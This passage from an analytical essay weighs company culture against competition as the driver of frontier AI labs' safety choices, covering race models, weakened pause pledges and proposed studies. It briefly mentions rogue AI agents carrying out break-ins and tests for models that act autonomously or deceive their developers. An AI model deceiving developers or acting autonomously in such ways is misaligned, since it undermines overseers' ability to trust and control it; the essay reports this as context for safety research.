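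In one of the paper's examples, a firm has a small lead, the danger is 0.9, and only the rival's behaviour varies. If the rival will slow down after catching up, the leader can slow down now and both will stay safe. If the rival will always race, slowing down until the rival catches up costs the leader about 1.5% of the value of its future profits. That loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit will race to avoid it.

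This analysis assumes that each firm can see the other's progress immediately. But companies use models internally before the public hears of them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up then gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival can respond. If the delay is six months and g is 0.5, the lead equals three months of development at full speed.

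At moderate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one makes cheating too profitable. When danger is very high, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. A company's habit of secrecy can therefore make restraint harder for its rivals as well as for itself.

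### Four companies weaken the same promise

The best evidence that different companies behave alike comes from their safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

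Anthropic's change is the most striking, because its founders had left OpenAI to build a more careful company. Semafor describes its original 2023 policy as a pledge to stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless Anthropic could be certain the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed that pledge. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

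Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise because of pressure it expected.

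The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
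- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where a firm promise would matter most. The first closely resembles the rule in the race model, in which the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it.

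Four companies with different founders and owners have ended up with similar positions on safety, as we would expect if competition overrides culture. But they could also have copied one another. One of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic cannot have started the trend, though, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic may have weakened its promise partly because OpenAI already had, in which case OpenAI's choice added to the competitive pressure on Anthropic.

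### Offers to slow down

While they were weakening their promises to pause alone, the leading companies became more willing to talk about slowing down together:

| 2026 | Who | Offer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | To support a pause | Other companies and countries pausing too |
| June | Anthropic | To help create a way to slow or pause development | Leading laboratories taking part, and proof that they had slowed |
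| June | OpenAI | To support the option of slowing down | Governments deciding the rules |
| September | Amodei, Anthropic | To admit outside evaluators, then limit the pace | Nothing for the evaluators; agreement among companies and governments for the limits |
| November | OpenAI | To accept limits on how capable AI becomes | Rival laboratories accepting them as well |
| November | Anthropic | To delay training its next model by at least six weeks | Nothing |

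In June, Anthropic and OpenAI set out their positions within a day of each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*) that he doubted Anthropic's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

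The Future of Life Institute complained that no company had offered to move first, and that the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge. An offer to slow down only if others do reveals little about a company's motives. A company that sincerely wants to slow down has good reason to set that condition, but one with no intention of slowing down could make the same offer, knowing that its conditions are unlikely to be met.

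OpenAI became more specific in November, when Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and lower numbers are better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI measures it on its own private code, before the later stages of training. Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

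On November 30, Altman and Brockman called for limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarizes two of his objections. Each company measures perplexity on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. And if companies capped only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards models for successful answers, which Kaplan warned might be more dangerous. He pointed out that two OpenAI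 models, GPT-4o and o1, scored nearly the same on OpenAI's measure but, because of the later training, scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index.

Kaplan's post also discussed evaluators working inside the laboratories, whereas neither of OpenAI's essays included outside checks. This omission could be serious in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that measured its own compliance with a limit could secretly break it and build up a lead before anyone noticed. Kaplan also had a stake in outside checks, since Anthropic had already admitted evaluators and could ask other companies to do the same without doing anything more itself.

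### Anthropic's delay

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. The delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders who had been building models.

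*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to the model's release, while Nolan reports that the delay applies to training. The difference matters because a company that has only postponed a release can still use the model to build the next one. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had separately held back some launches and limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing.

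This is strong evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, and its rivals had not agreed to do anything in return. Its shares still rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors may have been reacting to other news, such as rumours about a breakthrough in cryptography, but the rise makes it harder to argue that shareholders will never tolerate a delay.

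The six-week wait is weaker evidence for culture. A company near the front has room to wait that long, and the race model predicts that leaders will be more careful when they have room. Critics had also been pressuring Anthropic, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day it listed. Six weeks is short, too. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor, but Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days.

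OpenAI has slowed down too. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause after the summer's break-ins had lasted several weeks. The pauses may be another case of similar companies responding alike to similar events. Competition is only one of the conditions they share, and others can push them towards caution.

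### Where the companies still differ

Companies under similar pressure have made different choices, most clearly about when to release their chatbots. In 2022 Anthropic held Claude back while OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT, though either could have launched first.

OpenAI and Anthropic also test differently. Two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI examined the widest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for whether models act autonomously or deceive their developers. By November, Anthropic was restricting internal use of a new model during testing, whereas many teams at OpenAI had used GPT-5.5 before its outside tests ended. But Anthropic's restriction came after break-ins over the summer, and OpenAI is the only company that told the institute how its outside tests related to internal use, so Anthropic may have done no better with its earlier models.

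The companies differ more in openness. Of the nine in the index, only Anthropic publishes both a description of how its models should behave and the standing instructions its chatbot receives. OpenAI publishes only the description, xAI has released some of its instructions, and the other six publish neither. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies for protecting whistleblowers.

Publishing such documents barely slows a company down, though. A promise to pause even if rivals don't could lose it the lead, and all four companies that had made one retreated from it. This pattern suggests that culture has the most influence where caution does little to slow a company down. If so, a company's openness may be a poor guide to how it will behave when a rival is about to overtake it.

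Military work is a more expensive test of a company's values. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their AI, apparently because of competition, but they did not all stop at the same point. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. xAI, by contrast, committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints". Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep to its values even when it loses substantial business, though not that it would accept a similar loss to test a model for longer.

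### Rivals' habits are part of the competition

The effects of culture and competition are hard to separate because a company's competitive position includes how its rivals behave. In the race experiment, the best predictor of an Unsafe move was the opponent's last move, which was also a person's choice. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT became part of Google's competitive position within weeks.

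In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks competition for researchers can favour caution. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures, but a company competing for the same researchers would have a reason to respond.

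He acknowledges that although a company has more influence over others when it leads, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A careful company following this plan could therefore improve its rivals' habits while also making them hurry.

When companies influence each other, simply comparing them can also hide the effect of culture. Suppose one company wants to test each model for 10 weeks and its rival wants to test for 2, but competition makes each give 20% weight to its own preference and 80% to the other's actual testing time. The careful company then tests for about 6.4 weeks and the hasty one for about 5.6.

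The hasty company's culture shortened its rival's testing by more than three and a half weeks, even though the two companies' testing times differed by less than a week. If people who wanted 10 weeks of testing, as the rival did, took over the hasty company, both companies would test for 10 weeks. An observer who saw only the small difference between the companies might wrongly conclude that culture hardly matters.

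The weights are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If companies gave no weight to their own preferences, the example would have no single answer, because any testing period could persist as long as both companies kept to it. Past habits or chance would determine which one they settled on. But if the hasty company ignored its rival and always tested for 2 weeks, the careful one could test for only 3.6 weeks. The effect of one company's culture therefore depends heavily on whether its rivals are willing to follow.

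## How could the effect of culture be tested?

To measure how much weight companies give to their own habits, researchers have to compare companies, and there are very few of them. Such a comparison can establish little even when the gap looks large, as it does in the July 2026 safety scores. The three Chinese companies scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47, an average of 0.74. The five American companies, counting Google DeepMind, scored 2.66, 2.28, 2.01, 1.32 and 0.65, an average of 1.78.

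A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a gap like this. If three of the eight scores were assigned to "China" at random, there would be 56 possible sets. The real Chinese scores add up to 2.22, and only three of the 56 sets have a total that low: the real one and the two in which xAI replaces either Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/56, or about 0.054, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

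That figure applies if the researcher predicted in advance that the Chinese companies would score lower. A researcher who would have been just as interested in the opposite result has to count two more sets, which raises the p-value to 0.089. Better measurement would not help much. Even if the Chinese companies had taken the bottom three places, the p-value would have been 1/56, or 0.018, the lowest this comparison can give.

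A clear result would still not isolate culture, because the Chinese companies also have fewer chips, less money and different regulators. The scores are also more closely linked to whether a company returned the Future of Life Institute's survey than to its nationality. Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek did not return it, and their scores add up to 1.99, the lowest total among the 56 possible groups of three from the eight companies. New editions of the index will not solve the problem, because they mostly grade the same companies again.

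Better designs compare a company with its own past, or compare people who face the same competition. Nobody appears to have published or registered such a study of frontier AI companies. Even for other industries, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) names only three notable papers that had studied innovation races with real data.

### Before and after a change at one company

A company's country and main products seldom change from one year to the next, so comparing a company with its own past removes many confounders. A founder's exit, a merger or a share sale could change its culture quickly. Researchers would need testing times for several launches before and after the event, and staff surveys to confirm that the culture changed. They would then subtract the change in testing time at similar companies over the same period. If testing fell from six weeks to four after a founder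 left, and from five to four at the similar companies, only one of the two lost weeks could be due to the departure.

But whatever caused the event may also have caused the haste. A founder may leave because the company has already decided to speed up, and Google merged its two AI laboratories while it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. A founder's sudden illness would be a better test than a resignation. A share sale is the weakest test of culture, since it also changes a company's finances and legal duties. Competitors are an imperfect comparison too, since one company's haste can make them hurry too.

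If staff reported a real change in what their company praised and punished, but the time it spent on testing changed in the same way as its competitors' did, that would be evidence against an effect of culture, unless the competitors had followed the company's lead.

### Answering a rival's launch

Researchers could measure how long each company takes to respond to a rival's release with a comparable model. This would take few resources because release dates are public. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper, includes a calendar of 29 major releases by five developers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) assembled data on 785 model versions from 64 developers for *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*.

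A test would have to compare companies in similar race positions, because a company that is behind may hurry regardless of its culture. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that disk drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more. The effects were weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, which had less reason to react to rivals. Similarly, an AI laboratory that mainly supplies its parent company's products should react less to rivals than one that sells to outside developers. If it reacts just as fast, its market position is a poor explanation for its speed.

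The biggest obstacle is that rivals launch models so often that researchers have very little chance to observe how companies behave when no rival is active. Zhang and colleagues found that a developer's flagship faces 48 to 74 comparable rival releases over its life, more than one every two weeks. They found only 310 four-week windows without a comparable release. In those windows, a model's share of revenue on a large online marketplace fell by about 21%, almost as much as the 23% drop after a rival's launch.

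Zhang and colleagues also explain the timing of releases without referring to culture. In their model, each launch has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation and safety work, so a company saves up improvements until they justify that cost. Suppose a launch is worthwhile after six points of improvement. A company that gains two points a month will launch every three months, and one that gains four will launch every six weeks. The faster company looks more aggressive, although both follow the same rule.

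Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Moonshot's Kimi K3, perhaps because it already had the model ready. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions speculation that American labs keep trained models in reserve for when a rival releases one, but no public evidence confirms it.

Companies can launch at the same time without reacting to one another, for example because they all received new chips. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson used internal data from ten large drug companies to adjust for events that affected them all. The companies' research spending was then only weakly correlated, which did not fit the idea that each simply matched its rivals.

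Researchers could adjust AI companies' response times in a similar way for race position, pace of improvement and shared events. If the response times no longer differed, there would be little left for culture to explain. If differences remained, researchers would need testing records to see whether the quicker companies had given up any caution.

### Comparing teams and following people

Hill and Stein provide the best model for a study of teams. They examined scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Competition is fiercest over "high-potential" structures, those likely to attract many citations. Scientists finished these more than two months faster than low-potential structures, but the high-potential structures were about 0.7 standard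 deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared most scientists with publicly funded groups that aimed to cover many kinds of protein and cared less about publishing first. Suppose quality is 0.6 lower for high-potential structures than for low-potential ones among the competitive scientists, but only 0.2 lower in the public groups. Difficulty could explain the 0.2 drop found in both, leaving 0.4 for competition. In the real data, the drop was steeper among the competitive scientists.

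Researchers could make a similar comparison within an AI company, between two teams that prepare similar products against similar rivals but treat bad news differently. Both teams would have the same owner and access to the same chips. Researchers would need each team's test reports, launch schedules and answers to a culture survey. However, managers may give the riskiest products to the most cautious team, which would give that team a good reason to test for longer. The teams would also need similar bonuses, because the public groups in biology had less to gain from being first, and their care may have reflected incentives more than values. If both teams dropped the same tests whenever a rival came close, their cultures would seem to make little difference.

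The choice of outcome matters as much as the comparison, and a study of racing needs a measure of quality that developers cannot improve just by being early. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) applied Hill and Stein's framework to 66,935 models that developers had adapted from other people's open models. With downloads held constant, each month of delay was associated with about 3% fewer "likes" on Hugging Face. But likes measure popularity, so a developer who rushed out an unsafe model could still get many of them.

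Researchers could also ask people, before and after they change employers, how often they request more tests or object to a launch. Each person's training stays the same while the surrounding culture changes. But people choose their moves, and someone who joins a more careful company may have become more worried before leaving the old one. People who changed employers because another company bought their start-up would be more informative, since few of them chose their new employer. If they behaved as before in a company with a different culture but a similar position in the race, that would suggest the culture had little influence on them.

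### Surveys, games and court records

A survey can hold competition constant by describing the same hypothetical launch to staff at different AI companies. Hill and Stein used a similar method with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Scientists expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when a project seemed very competitive. If staff at different AI companies gave the same answers, that would be evidence against an effect of culture. But respondents might picture their own company's real situation instead of the one described.

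Staff may also be poor at predicting what their company would do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, as well as how finely the questions distinguished between answers. It also notes that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Coventry University are already surveying staff at six frontier companies about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. But AIWI promises not to compare companies, and participants need not name their employer. This makes it safer to answer, but it also prevents the survey from showing whether culture differs between companies.

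Researchers could also repeat the race game described earlier with AI staff who do similar jobs in China, the United States and Europe. They would compare players' first moves and their responses to an opponent's Unsafe move. Nationality did not significantly predict moves in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, but the experiment was not designed to compare countries. Differences between countries could also come from the translation or from who agrees to play. If staff from all three places played alike, national culture would be a less likely cause of any differences between their companies.

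Having AI models play the staff would be much cheaper, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models adopt more extreme strategies in such races and vary less than people do.

Court cases provide evidence of real decisions rather than hypothetical ones. The messages released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could show whether people wrote differently about testing after hearing of a rival's progress. If records from several companies showed the same shift after the same news, competition would be a simpler explanation than culture. But researchers would need every message from a fixed period, not just those lawyers chose to present. Companies may also write less down in future. One person interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing material if the two sides had to share documents.

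### Access, secrecy and retaliation

Most of these designs need records that only the companies have. Direct competitors will sometimes give the same researchers their internal data, as drug companies did for Cockburn and Henderson. But four drug companies also helped pay for that work, which could have let them influence it. AI companies have more to hide, and may say that research would reveal trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others used this argument when they lobbied against laws that protect whistleblowers. A fair agreement would let a company remove technical secrets from a paper but not veto its findings.

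Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers shows the risks of self-policing. Research that depends on a company's permission has a similar weakness, because the company can withdraw permission when the results become awkward.

Asking staff directly avoids this problem but puts them at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. They point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. An employee who tells a researcher about a hasty but legal launch may therefore have no protection. California and the European Union have since added protections for AI workers, but retaliation remains hard to prove.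 The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement.

Anonymity reduces the risk but makes it harder to confirm that participants work where they say they do. To check this, AIWI asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and monitors "metadata on survey completion". Yet AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the same web page. It may mean different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction could easily alarm a nervous employee.

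A study of AI companies should also avoid processing confidential interviews on those companies' systems. Field and colleagues removed names from their interviews and let participants review their quotes before publication. But they gave the anonymised transcripts to Anthropic's model, Claude, to help classify the answers, and some of the people they interviewed worked at Anthropic.

Even perfect anonymity would not make participants representative. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. People who won't speak in front of colleagues may not trust a stranger's survey either. Suppose that 14% of staff respond, as in Field and colleagues' study, and 60% of them say that managers would cut tests to beat a rival. The share of all staff who believe this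 could be anywhere from 8% to 94%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

Published complaints are even harder to compare. AIWI has documented 22 whistleblower cases at seven AI and technology companies, but a company may have many cases because people there feel safer speaking up.

### A study that researchers could run now

A survey based on hypothetical launches could avoid several of these problems, because it needs neither a company's permission nor any confidential facts.

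**Hypothesis.** When companies face the same rival, those with a stronger safety culture give up less testing.

**Sample.** The study would recruit 480 people who train, test or release models, 120 each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At the 14% response rate of Field and colleagues' long interviews, that would take about 3,400 invitations, though a ten-minute survey might get a higher rate. An independent organisation would confirm each person's job and issue a single-use code. The researchers would never learn the participants' names, and the organisation would never see their answers.

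At each company, 40 of the 120 participants, chosen at random, would rate its safety culture from 1 to 5, using statements such as "People who delay a launch over a failed test are respected here". They would also rate an unrelated statement about the office, to correct for general mood. The other 80 would not see these questions. They would read about two launches, in random order and mixed with unrelated scenarios.

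In both versions of the launch, a new model has six weeks of planned testing left. The company is level with its closest rival, has enough chips and money, and its investors would accept a delay. In one version, no rival is about to launch, while in the other, a rival has announced that it will release an equally capable model in two weeks. Participants predict how many of the six weeks their company's leaders would keep in each version. If someone answers six without the rival launch and four with it, they expect the rival to shorten testing by two weeks. A more pessimistic participant might answer five and three, but the difference would still be two weeks.

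The researchers would preregister their plan and publish the ranking of the four companies by culture score before looking at the launch answers. They would then rank the companies by how little testing they gave up. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders, so if culture made no difference, the two rankings would match exactly only about 4% of the time. The researchers would also estimate the gap between each pair of companies, with a margin of error of just under half a week if individual results have a standard deviation of 1.5 weeks.

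The hypothesis would fail if the culture scores clearly differed but every gap between companies was less than one week, even after allowing for the margin of error. It would also fail if the companies with stronger safety cultures clearly gave up more testing. A non-significant result alone would leave the question open, because the study might have been too small to detect a real difference.

Four companies are enough to disprove the claim that every company would cut the same corners, but not to measure the effect of culture across the industry. Participants would also be predicting decisions rather than making them. If a lawsuit later revealed how long one of these companies had tested a model after a rival's announcement, researchers could check its staff's predictions against that.
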